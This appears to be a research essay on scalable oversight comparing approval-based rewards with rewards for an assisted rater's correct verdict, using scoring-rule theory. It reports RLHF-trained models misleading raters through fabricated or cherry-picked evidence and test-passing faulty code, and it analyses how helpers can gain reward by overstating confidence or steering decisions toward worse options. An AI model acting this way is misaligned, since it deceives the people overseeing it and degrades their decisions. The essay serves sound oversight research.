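# Rewarding AI assistance by whether the assisted rater reaches the correct verdict

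## What is rewarded: the rater's approval or the rater's accuracy

Developers of AI systems rely on people to judge the systems' outputs, for example whether an answer is correct, a program works, or a summary matches its source. This gets harder as outputs grow longer and more technical. One remedy is to give the person an AI assistant that writes a critique, an explanation or a summary of the evidence, which the person can use in reaching a decision. This work is part of scalable oversight, the attempt to keep human supervision accurate as AI systems become more capable. Developers usually train the assistant by rewarding it when people approve of what it writes. Some proposals would instead reward it when the person who used it reaches the conclusion known to be true.

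### A code answer with a hidden bug

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, gives an example in which a user asks for a Python function that takes a file path and returns the file, but refuses access to anything outside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's answer converts the path to its absolute form and tests whether the result starts with "/safedir". A reader who skims the code sees a security check in the right place. But a path into a directory named "/safedir_old" starts with the same characters, so the function would open files it should refuse. A symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location, creates a similar vulnerability. CriticGPT, a model OpenAI had trained to write critiques, identified both weaknesses and suggested a sounder way to compare the directories.

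The *helper* is the AI system that writes the critique. The *rater* is the person who decides whether the code is acceptable, and the *verdict* is that decision, either "this answer is correct" or "this answer is wrong". *Ground truth* is the answer used to check the verdict, obtained independently of the rater. Here anyone can obtain it by running the function on a path into "/safedir_old" and seeing whether the file opens.

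Let *y* be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and let *v* be 1 if the rater accepts the answer and 0 if the rater rejects it. In its simplest form, an *approval reward* gives the helper *v*. A *verdict-accuracy reward* gives 1 when *v* = *y* and 0 otherwise. For the faulty path check, *y* is 0, so a helper whose text leads the rater to accept the code receives 1 under the approval reward and 0 under the verdict-accuracy reward. A rater can also approve of the help rather than the answer, for example by scoring a critique for quality. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT this way, with contractors rating critiques and the training favouring those with high ratings. High ratings may accompany better verdicts, but the reward does not guarantee that they do.

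The natural measure of a helper's value is *uplift*, the rater's accuracy with help minus the accuracy without it. Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on work at Google DeepMind, described an experiment in which raters judged the factual accuracy of AI responses with and without a fact-checking assistant. She warned that even when help raises average accuracy, raters may do worse than they would have done alone on the cases where the assistant is wrong. This is *over-reliance*, which means accepting the helper's conclusion when it is wrong and the rater could have done better unaided.

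### How ratings become reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method for training models on human judgments. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked non-experts to compare pairs of short segments of an agent's behaviour in Atari games and simulated robot movement. The agents learned these tasks from feedback on less than 1% of their interactions. With language models, people compare or rate a sample of outputs. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those ratings, because people are too slow and costly to rate every output. Finally, they adjust the language model by trial and error so that its outputs score higher with the reward model. The method assumes, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) puts it, that the preference data reflects an unknown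 "ground truth reward" that captures what the developers want.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish whether an output is correct, whether a human working under time pressure calls it correct, and what score the reward model gives it. This assumption treats the three as one, but training directly optimizes only the reward model's score. If raters tend to accept long, assertive answers whatever their content, a reward model fitted to their ratings will share the tendency, and training will favour sounding right wherever that is easier than being right. A weak rater's blind spots become targets for optimization because high scores are easier to get there. The general name for the result is *reward hacking*, which means gaining reward by exploiting errors in how it is measured instead of by doing the task.

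There is plenty of evidence of such blind spots. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of Anthropic preference data, in which evaluators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. The paper also notes that OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update in April 2025 after the model became excessively flattering. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a survey of major RLHF papers, which found that most of their methods sections gave no statistics on how far raters agreed with one another.

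Some ratings may not express a settled judgment. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that annotators' inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was systematic and leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's classification of harm for 18.6% of prompts. Rewarding verdict accuracy would not fix such data, since questions of value often have no independent answer to check against. The proposal applies to questions of fact, or to questions that can be turned into them, such as whether a program meets its specification.

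### One hundred answers, two rankings

An invented example shows the difference between the rewards. A rater judges 100 answers, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong. Alone, the rater accepts 60 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones. With a persuasive helper, which argues for whatever answer is being judged, the rater accepts 70 right answers and 28 wrong ones. With a critical helper, which looks for faults and points them out, the rater accepts 65 right answers and 6 wrong ones. Correct verdicts are the right answers accepted plus the wrong answers rejected.

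| | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | All acceptances | Correct verdicts | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater alone | 60 | 15 | 75 | 60 + 15 = 75 | |
| With persuasive helper | 70 | 28 | 98 | 70 + 2 = 72 | −3 |
| With critical helper | 65 | 6 | 71 | 65 + 24 = 89 | +14 |

An approval reward favors the persuasive helper, with which the rater accepts 98 answers, over the critical helper, with which the rater accepts 71. The critical helper even scores below no help at all, since the unaided rater accepts 75. Rewarding correct verdicts instead puts the critical helper ahead, 89 to 72. By this measure, the rater does worse with the persuasive helper than without help, and the 72 correct verdicts are only two more than the rater would get by accepting every answer unread.

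The persuasive helper leads the rater to accept ten right answers that the rater would otherwise have rejected, compared with only five for the critical helper. It does harm only on the wrong answers, where it leads the rater to accept thirteen more. Which helper produces more correct verdicts depends on how many answers are wrong. If the acceptance rates stay the same but 95 of the 100 answers are right, the rater reaches about 95 correct verdicts with the persuasive helper and about 92 with the critical one. The two helpers do equally well when roughly 91 answers in 100 are right. A developer who wants the verdict-accuracy reward to favour criticism therefore needs enough wrong answers in the training set, or must count a mistaken acceptance as worse than a mistaken rejection.

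### Approval without accuracy in an experiment

Wen and colleagues measured this divergence with real raters on two tasks with known answers. The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They cut each question down to two answer choices, and several readers without a time limit had settled which was correct. The model picked an answer and wrote an argument for it, so the same system produced the answer and helped the rater judge it. The programming task used APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each, and the rater saw only the program.

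The team trained models with three different rewards. For the reading task, it used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on question-and-argument pairs and the other on general preferences from the public website ChatbotArena. For programming, the reward was whether a solution passed the two simplest tests. This imitated raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions per task, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. Raters had a reason to be accurate because they earned more for correct verdicts ($3 against $1.50 in the reading task), but the model was rewarded for approval or an imitation of it.

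| Reward used in training | Change in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, model of raters' verdicts | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, model of general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

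Approval rose in every case, but correctness hardly changed. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance when there are two possible answers. Carelessness does not explain the errors, since raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. In the reading task, the trained model fabricated or cherry-picked evidence more convincingly and argued for wrong answers more consistently. Its faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, which led raters to rely less on reading the code and more on writing a few tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed all of its rater's tests but only 26.8% of those in the dataset.

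In an additional run, the same team replaced the imperfect reward with one based on whether the answer was actually correct. Correctness rose, and the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted grew much less than under the imperfect rewards. In the reading task, however, the explanations were generally unconvincing and led raters to choose "I'm not sure", because the reward depended only on the answer and not on how useful the explanation was. Rewarding correct answers therefore differs from rewarding correct verdicts, since a model can answer correctly without helping the rater see that the answer is correct.

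How far these results apply to ordinary training is disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage. The model being trained received so little of it that about 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. Such a model can hardly learn to answer correctly, so it is left with learning to persuade. When they supplied the full text, moved to a newer model with a longer input limit and made other changes, training with the general-preference reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In a further run, they cut the text again but kept the newer model. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text does not account for the whole original result.

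*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They said that such cuts are common in popular training software, and that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people with little time cannot check long texts either.

The critique is mostly about how often standard RLHF produces misleading models, and it is persuasive on that point because a developer who could give the reward model the source text would do so. It does not undermine the measurements on people, since Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Withholding the passage from the reward model is close to the case that matters for choosing between the two rewards, where whoever assigns the reward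 cannot check the answer and a persuasive argument therefore gets the same reward as a sound one.

### Recursive reward modeling and the rating of help

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda written mainly at DeepMind, is an early and detailed description of using trained AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, a method it calls *recursive reward modeling*. A user first trains an agent on tasks simple enough to judge directly. That agent then helps the user evaluate a second agent on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. The paper's example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user too long, so assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar and trace the characters' development, and the user rates the novel using their reports. Debate, in which two AI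 systems argue before a judge, dates from the same year.

The scheme assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues admit that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, where the answer is so short that judging it may be as hard as finding it. They argue that the assumption holds if the user also demands an explanation, because an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to write. But the raters in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had explanations, and they accepted more of the bad ones after the model was trained.

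In the agenda proposed by Leike and colleagues, the assistants are also rewarded for the user's approval. Their tasks are "in turn trained with reward modeling", so the user rates the plot summary just as the user rates the novel. This is reasonable where the user can check the help, for instance by comparing a summary with a chapter. It is weaker where the user needs help because checking is too hard, since a fluent summary that omits a hole in the plot may be rated as highly as an accurate one. Leike and colleagues left open whether an assistant's errors would grow as they passed up the chain. For the narrower job of deciding how to split an evaluation into parts, they mentioned that feedback could come from real-world outcomes, but they did not develop this into a reward for assistants that depends on whether the user's final judgment proves correct.

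Six years later, in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk that covered CriticGPT, Leike (2024) asked whether training a critic to be helpful makes the judge more accurate. He said developers care about accuracy, and much less about helpfulness for its own sake.

Rewarding the assistant for the rater's accuracy raises three questions: where the known answers come from, what else the reward encourages, and whether the skill carries over to questions without known answers. Leike listed some ways to get known answers, including running a program to see what happens, paying a better expert, and planting an error at a known place in an answer. He expected observable outcomes and better experts to be unavailable for the hardest tasks, and planted errors may not resemble the mistakes that models make on their own.

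Even with a perfect answer key, a correct verdict does not show how the rater reached it. A helper that knows the answer can show the rater the line where the path check fails, or it can confidently assert that the code is unsafe, and a trusting rater will give the same verdict either way. The difference becomes visible when the helper is mistaken, because only a rater who was shown the line can test the claim. And if an answer key exists, a developer can mark the answers without a rater. Training a helper on such tasks is therefore worthwhile only if what it learns still improves people's verdicts on questions that nobody can yet mark.

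## Theory: how to score a rater's verdict

Rewarding the helper with 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one ignores how sure the rater is. It also gives the helper credit for verdicts the rater would have reached alone. A developer can address the first problem by asking the rater for a probability, and the second by subtracting the score of a rater who had no help.

### Three forms of the reward

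As before, *y* is the truth and *v* is the rater's yes-or-no verdict, each 1 or 0. Let *x* be the question and the answer being judged, taken together, and let *z* be the helper's message. After reading *x* and *z*, the rater gives either *v* or a probability *q* that the answer is correct. The probability a rater states after reading *x* alone is *q*₀, and *S* is a rule that scores a probability against the truth.

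| Form | Reward to the helper | What the raters supply |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 if *v* = *y*, otherwise 0 | Accept or reject |
| Probability score | *S*(*q*, *y*) | A probability |
| Uplift | *S*(*q*, *y*) − *S*(*q*₀, *y*) | A probability with help and one without |

The helper has no access to *y* when it writes, and *z* appears in none of the formulas, so the message affects the reward only by changing what the rater concludes. All three forms require the developer to learn *y* regardless of the verdict. This requirement fails when the verdict determines which outcome can be observed.

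*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the yes-or-no form in a task where people judge whether a person or an AI system wrote a short text. Readers of the same explanation disagree, so the target for each text and explanation is the share of readers who choose correctly. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a probability score as the reward, the logarithm of the probability that a reader gives to the true answer after reading the model's text.

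*ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) bases its reward on uplift. The helper picks out findings in a document, such as a radiology report, for someone who already has a recommendation, such as a vision model's estimate of risk. Its reward depends on how much the findings raise the best attainable payoff above what the recommendation alone allows. The calculation assumes a decision-maker who responds perfectly to an estimated probability of each outcome, so no person's verdict enters the reward.

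### Log and squared-error scores

A rule for scoring probabilities is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if every other statement gives a worse one. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, name the log score and the squared-error score as the most popular strictly proper rules. The squared-error score is also called the Brier score, after Brier (1950). Forecasters usually write both as penalties, but here the signs are reversed so that higher is better. If *q* is the stated probability that the answer is correct, the log score is ln *q* when it is correct and ln(1 − *q*) when it is wrong. The squared-error score is −(*q* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

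Suppose the answer is correct with probability *p*. The expected log score for stating *q* is

*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*).

Its slope in *q* is *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). This is positive when *q* is below *p*, zero when *q* equals *p*, and negative above it, so the only maximum is at *q* = *p*. For the squared-error score, multiplying out gives

−*p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = −(*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*).

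Only the first term on the right depends on *q*, and it is largest, at zero, when *q* = *p*. The second term is the loss that even a perfect forecaster incurs because the outcome is uncertain. Misstating the probability therefore lowers the expected score by (*q* − *p*)² under squared error. *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) points out that under the log score the reduction is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

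A more obvious rule fails this test. It rewards the helper with the probability that the rater placed on the truth, which is *q* if the answer is correct and 1 − *q* if it is wrong. With *p* = 0.7, the expected reward is 0.3 + 0.4*q*, which is highest at *q* = 1, so the helper would do best by making the rater certain that the answer is correct when it is only 70% likely to be.

### A helper that is 70% sure

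Suppose a helper has examined an answer and correctly estimates a 70% chance that it is right. Its message determines the rater's final belief about the answer. The table gives the expected reward for five final beliefs, assuming the rater accepts the answer when they think the probability that it is right is above one half and tosses a coin at exactly one half.

| Rater's final probability | Yes or no | Squared error | Log |
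|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.250 | −0.693 |
| 0.55 | 0.70 | −0.233 | −0.658 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.210 | −0.611 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | −0.273 | −0.935 |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | −0.300 | −∞ |

Both probability scores are best at 0.70 and rank a rater at 0.95 below one who stayed at 0.50 and learned nothing. The yes-or-no reward is the same for 0.55, 0.70 and 0.95 because all three lead to "accept". In Dimitriadis and colleagues' terms, this reward is proper but not strictly proper, because all forecasts on the same side of the threshold receive the same reward.

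With real raters this indifference becomes a preference for overstatement, because some raters will reject an answer even when told it is probably correct. Suppose an honest "70% likely" leads 80 raters in 100 to accept an answer, while "certainly correct" leads 98 to accept it. The expected share of correct verdicts is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.62 for the honest message and 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.02 ≈ 0.69 for the confident one. The confident message therefore earns a higher yes-or-no reward on average, even though it misinforms raters about the strength of the evidence.

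The same problem arises when developers train a model on its own answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes the 1-or-0 reward as a standard choice for this training. *SanSi* (2026), which covers a model that chooses between options, observes that such a reward "trains the answer, not the probability". To fix this, it subtracts the model's stated probability from the reward. On average, training then follows the slope of half the squared-error score.

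Taking a logarithm does not by itself produce a proper score of a rater's belief. Shu and colleagues train on the logarithm of the predicted share of readers who choose correctly, with a floor to limit extreme values. They note that this preserves the ranking of explanations for a given text, which is true once the label is fixed. But the helper does not have the label when it writes. If it assigns a 70% probability to the text being AI-written, its expected log reward is highest when 70% of readers call the text AI-written and 30% do not. Expected accuracy is then 58%, but it would be 70% if every reader chose the likelier option. The formula resembles that of Band and colleagues, but its probability is a share of readers rather than one reader's confidence. Shu and colleagues list the log transformation as a limitation and leave a comparison with the direct average to future work.

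Proper scoring rules were designed for forecasters who report their own beliefs, but here the rater makes the report and the helper receives the reward. The result carries over if the helper can predict how the rater will respond, though if the rater under-reacts, the helper may score best by overstating the case. The rater also needs a reason to report honestly. A rater who earns a bonus for each correct yes-or-no verdict gains nothing by distinguishing a probability of 0.70 from one of 0.95.

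When the helper can nearly always establish the truth, as with a bug it can reproduce, these differences are small and a yes-or-no verdict is easier to collect. The differences matter most on hard questions, where an honest helper would often be unsure.

### Subtracting the unaided score

For a given question and truth, the unaided score *S*(*q*₀, *y*) is the same whatever the helper writes. Subtracting it lowers the expected reward of every message by the same amount, so it doesn't change which message is best. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) states more generally that two scoring rules differing only by a function of the outcome impose the same penalty for departing from the true probability.

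This holds only if the message cannot influence the baseline, so the developer must collect the unaided verdict before the rater sees the message, or collect it from other people. Repeated use can also distort the baseline. Raters who come to depend on a helper may get worse at judging alone, and a baseline measured on them later would make the helper look more useful.

The equivalence also fails if some messages receive a fixed reward. Guo and colleagues give a reward of zero to findings that do not occur in the document, to avoid rewarding made-up findings. A real finding that makes the decision worse has negative uplift, so it scores below a made-up one.

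Subtracting unaided accuracy from the reward can make it less noisy, because part of the variation in raw scores comes from question difficulty. Suppose half the questions are easy, and raters get them right 95% of the time alone and 98% with help. The other half are hard, and raters get them right 50% of the time alone and 70% with help. The yes-or-no reward then has a variance of 0.134. Subtracting each question's average unaided accuracy reduces this to 0.122, but subtracting a single unaided verdict, scored 1 or 0, raises it to 0.271, because the variation in single verdicts is mostly chance. A useful baseline therefore needs several unaided verdicts per question or a good prediction of them.

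Some training methods already remove the effect of difficulty. Both Guo and colleagues and Shu and colleagues use a method in which the model writes several messages for the same question, and training compares each reward with the group's average. Uplift subtracts the same amount from every reward in the group, which cancels out in the comparison, so uplift and the raw score produce the same training signal.

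Even then, the unaided score shows where help can improve accuracy most. In the example above, assisted raters are more accurate on the easy questions (98% against 70%), but the helper provides more uplift on the hard ones (20 points against 3). A developer with a limited budget for raters would spend it on the hard questions. The unaided score also shows where help carries the most risk. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), which studied people making predictions with a model's assistance, found that the model's predictions generally helped when the person alone was inaccurate but could hurt when the person was accurate and the model was not.

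That study also shows why the choice of baseline matters. Seeing the model's prediction improved people's accuracy, but adding an explanation did no better than the prediction alone. The explanations would still appear useful if people who saw them were compared with people who had no help. For a helper whose job is to explain, the relevant comparison is with people who saw only the prediction, which resembles the baseline that Guo and colleagues use.

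### Unequal costs and unbalanced classes

Accepting faulty code may do far more damage than rejecting sound code. Suppose the penalty is 4 for a false acceptance and 1 for a false rejection. If an answer is correct with probability *q*, the expected penalty is 4(1 − *q*) for accepting it and *q* for rejecting it. The rater should accept only when *q* exceeds 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

With this threshold, the two beliefs in the 70% example lead to different actions. A rater at 0.70 rejects, with an expected loss of 0.70, while a rater at 0.95 accepts, with an expected loss of 4 × 0.3 = 1.20. Overconfidence did no harm when the errors were equally bad, but now it increases the expected loss, and a yes-or-no reward with the same weights would penalize it. That reward would still treat 0.85 and 0.95 the same, since both are above the threshold.

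Dimitriadis and colleagues describe Schervish's result that every proper score, apart from technical exceptions, is a weighted mixture of these rewards, with one reward for each possible threshold. The squared-error score weights all thresholds equally. If a helper moves a rater from 0.70 to 0.95 on a wrong answer, it loses points for every threshold in between, because the rater would now accept the answer at each of them. A developer who knows how much each kind of error matters can use the single matching threshold. A proper score is safer when the helper will serve people who weigh those errors differently.

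The log score puts much more weight on thresholds close to 0 and 1 than the squared-error score does. A single forecast of zero for something that happens makes the average log score infinitely bad. This happened to one of four solar-flare forecasts that Dimitriadis and colleagues compare, although its squared-error score was better than that of another forecast whose log score was finite. They quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who rejected the log score because under it such a mistake is "an unforgivable sin". This is a practical problem when rewarding helpers, because people do say "impossible" when they mean "very unlikely". Band and colleagues trained with the log score but did not evaluate with it, because their readers sometimes gave the true answer a probability of zero.

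The mix of right and wrong answers being judged affects every form of score. In the data that Shu and colleagues collected before training their helper, people were right 51.3% of the time when half the texts were human-written and half AI-written. They recognized 61.2% of the human-written texts but 41.2% of the AI-written ones. At the same recognition rates, they would score about 59% if nine texts in ten were human-written and about 43% if nine in ten were AI-written. A single average therefore doesn't show which errors people make.

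Probability scores also depend on the base rate *b*, the share of positive cases. *PredictaBoard* (2025) explains that someone who always states *b* has an average squared error of *b*(1 − *b*). That is 0.25 when half the answers are right, but only 0.0475 when 95% are right, even with no insight into any individual answer. Weather forecasters correct for this with a skill score, which *Skill of data based predictions versus dynamical models* (2013) defines as the fraction by which a forecast improves on a reference forecast. If the reference forecast is always 95%, reducing the error from 0.0475 to 0.038 gives a skill score of 20%.

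Balancing the training set makes "accept everything" a poor strategy, but it can make raters far too suspicious in ordinary use, where most answers may be right. Suppose an answer with some feature is 70% likely to be right in a balanced set. Suppose also that 95% of answers in ordinary use are right, and that the feature is as common among right answers, and among wrong answers, as it was in the balanced set. An answer with the feature is then about 98% likely to be right. If the helper learned to bring raters to 70%, raters who accept only above a threshold of 80% would reject answers they should accept. Developers who balance the classes therefore need to adjust the probabilities afterwards or tell raters the actual base rate.

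### From calibrated forecasts to good decisions

A rater's forecasts are calibrated if 70% of the answers given a probability of 70% are correct, and likewise for other probabilities. In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) prove that if forecasts are calibrated, choosing the action with the lowest expected loss according to the forecasts does at least as well, on average, as any other rule based on those forecasts. They also prove that the average loss calculated from the forecasts equals the average loss that follows.

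A rater gives each of 100 answers a 0.70 probability of being correct, and the penalties are again 4 for accepting a wrong answer and 1 for rejecting a correct one. If the forecasts are calibrated, 70 of the answers are correct, so rejecting them all incurs a penalty of 70 and accepting them all incurs 120, as the rater expects. A rater who gives the same answers a probability of 0.95 expects a penalty of 20 for accepting them, accepts them, and incurs 120. That is 50 more than rejecting them would have incurred and 100 more than the rater expected.

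Band and colleagues apply this result to people who read a model's text. Ideally they would reward the text for the decisions its readers make, but one can rarely trace a decision back to what someone read. They therefore define a model as linguistically calibrated if its text lets readers make calibrated forecasts, and they train for that with the log score. If the reward reached its maximum, the reader's forecast would equal the true probability, and both guarantees would follow for any loss function. Training will not reach that maximum, but weaker kinds of calibration still give guarantees for fewer decisions. For example, if only the probability of the reader's favoured answer is calibrated, the guarantees cover the choice between answering and saying "I don't know".

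Calibration alone is not enough to make help useful. If 70% of answers are right, a rater who says 0.70 every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Another calibrated rater might say 0.90 for half the answers and 0.50 for the rest. The first rater has an average squared error of 0.21 and the second 0.17. Suppose the penalty is 4 for accepting a wrong answer and 1 for rejecting a right one. The first rater then rejects everything, for an average penalty of 0.70 per answer, while the second accepts only the better half, for an average of 0.45. Proper scores reward the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as calibration, which makes them better training targets than a calibration measure.

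The guarantees rest on several assumptions about the rater:

- The rater chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, and does not depart from the forecast out of habit or caution.
- The choice depends on the case only through the forecast. Someone who is stricter with security code than with other code at the same stated probability falls outside the result.
- The costs are the same in every case. A faulty path check in a public server and one in a private script would have to be equally serious.
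- The guarantee concerns the average over many cases like those used to establish calibration, and does not extend to an individual decision.

Zhao and colleagues state the last three limits themselves. In their evaluation, Band and colleagues also told readers to ignore what they already knew about the answer. That instruction suits people who rely heavily on a model, but an expert reviewer combines the model's text with independent knowledge. Text that leaves a reader who follows the instruction calibrated may leave the expert overconfident, for instance if the text and the expert's knowledge draw on the same evidence and the expert counts it twice.

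### The route to the verdict

If a message that shows the evidence and one that merely sounds authoritative leave the rater at the same probability, no choice of costs, scoring rule or baseline will reward them differently. To favour the first, a developer has to restrict or examine the message itself.

Guo and colleagues impose one such restriction by refusing to reward findings absent from the document. Shu and colleagues impose another. Their explanations may only list features to look for, not state a conclusion, so that readers examine the text instead of adopting the system's answer. But the wording of a feature can still suggest a conclusion. In their example, an AI-written post describes its author as "pumped but pretty nervous". An explanation could fairly describe this phrase as a neatly balanced emotional contrast, which suggests a machine wrote it, or as informal, emotive language,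 which suggests a person did.

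## Theory: advice when the decision determines what is learned

Every reward in the previous section requires the developer to learn the truth whatever the rater concludes. This is often impossible. If a rater rejects a code change, nobody learns whether it would have worked in the live system, so the developer can score the helper's forecasts only for changes that were accepted. The same problem arises with job candidates who weren't hired and treatments that weren't given. When a message from the helper changes the decision, it also changes which forecast the developer can check.

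### A predictable failure

Suppose a decision maker must choose between two code changes. Option A would succeed with probability 0.5 and option B with probability 0.1, and the helper knows both probabilities. The decision maker believes the helper's forecasts and picks the option with the higher forecast. The developer then penalizes the helper by the squared error of its forecast for the chosen option.

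If the helper is honest, the decision maker takes A. The forecast of 0.5 is off by 0.5 whether A succeeds or fails, so the loss is 0.25. If the helper instead forecasts 0 for A and the true 0.1 for B, the decision maker takes B, and the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. The lie about A adds nothing to the loss because nobody tries A. The helper lowers its expected loss by 0.16 by steering the decision maker to B, whose likely failure is easier to predict, but the decision maker's chance of success falls from 50% to 10%.

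An honest forecast *p* for the chosen option has an expected loss of *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. If the better option succeeds with probability *a* and the worse one with probability *b*, the expected loss on the better option exceeds that on the worse one by (*a* − *b*)(1 − *a* − *b*). Steering toward the worse option therefore lowers the helper's expected loss whenever *a* + *b* < 1. When both options will probably succeed, the better one is also more predictable, so the helper has no incentive to steer toward the worse one. The risk of such steering is greatest on hard tasks, where most options fail.

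Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes an intensive-care unit where a certain type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. The outcome is easier to forecast without the care, with an expected squared error of 0.09 against 0.16. A forecaster scored on squared error therefore does best by stating a 90% chance of death without care and a higher chance with it, so that the unit withholds the care.

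Whether a model learns to do this depends on its training. A model fitted only to past records gets no reward for steering, since its forecasts could not have affected those decisions. Hudson warns, however, that it might still steer once people act on its predictions. Reinforcement learning with live raters rewards steering directly, because messages that lead raters to B receive higher reward.

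### Symmetric scores, decision markets and uplift

According to Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011) in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Othman and Sandholm's *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) was the first paper to formalize this problem. The 2010 paper assumes a single expert, two outcomes ("good" and "bad"), and a decision maker who always takes the option most likely to turn out well. Under those assumptions, no scoring rule that treats the two outcomes alike can make the expert reliably reveal the best option.

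The shape of proper scores explains this. Under a strictly proper rule, the expected score for an honest forecast is a strictly convex function of the true probability, meaning that it curves upward. If the rule also treats success and failure alike, the curve has the same height at *p* and 1 − *p*, so its lowest point is at one half. A near-certain failure then scores as well as a near-certain success, and both score better than an even chance. Replacing squared error with the log score doesn't help, because B still has the higher expected score (−0.325, compared with −0.693 for A).

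Othman and Sandholm also found a partial solution, which is to score success and failure differently. One way is to add a bonus of 1 to the squared-error score whenever the chosen option succeeds. An honest helper's expected score is then −*p*(1 − *p*) + *p* = *p*², which rises with the chance of success and is 0.25 for A and 0.01 for B. The helper now does best by getting A chosen and stating A's probability accurately, though it has no reason to be accurate about B. With a smaller bonus *c*, the helper can still gain by steering the choice to the worse option when the two chances of success add up to less than 1 − *c*, so in this example the bonus must exceed 0.4.

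Their work concerned decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. A decision market runs one forecasting market for each option. The decision maker takes the option that looks best and cancels the markets for the others. Forecasters earn money by improving on the previous forecast. Chen and colleagues give the example of a manager choosing between two developers. The market puts developer A's chance of finishing on time at 60% and developer B's at 80%, while an expert believes the true figures are 70% and 80%. If the expert reports honestly, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because they agreed with the forecast for B. The expert can earn money by correcting A's figure to 70% and pushing B's below that, so that the manager hires A.

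The uplift reward has the same flaw. Subtracting the unaided rater's score now affects which message is best, because the amount subtracted depends on the option chosen. Under squared error, the expected uplift from an honest forecast is the squared difference between the rater's unaided probability and the true one. Suppose the rater alone puts option A at 0.5, which is correct, and option B at 0.4, when the true figure is 0.1. A helper that confirms the figure for A gets an expected reward of zero, while one that falsely calls A hopeless, so that the rater chooses B, and then corrects the figure for B gets 0.09. The uplift reward therefore encourages helpers to steer raters toward whichever option the raters had misjudged most.

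### Taking every option some of the time

Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can make honest forecasts for every option an expert's unique best report only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Their proof supposes that, after some final forecast, the decision maker will never take option B. B's outcome then never enters the score, so two experts who agree about option A but disagree about B expect the same score from any given report. The same report is therefore best for both, but it cannot match both experts' beliefs.

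The result is nearly as strict for a single adviser. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) showed that the decision maker may then rule out an option after some forecasts, but that arbitrarily close to each of these is another forecast after which every option has some chance of being chosen.

Random choice is also sufficient, provided the developer divides each score by the probability that the decision maker would choose that option. An option with a one-in-ten chance of being chosen is scored a tenth as often but counts ten times as much, so the probability cancels out of the expected score. The helper then has the same incentive as if someone tested every option. The decision maker may set the probabilities after reading the forecasts, as long as the helper knows that every option will have some chance of being chosen.

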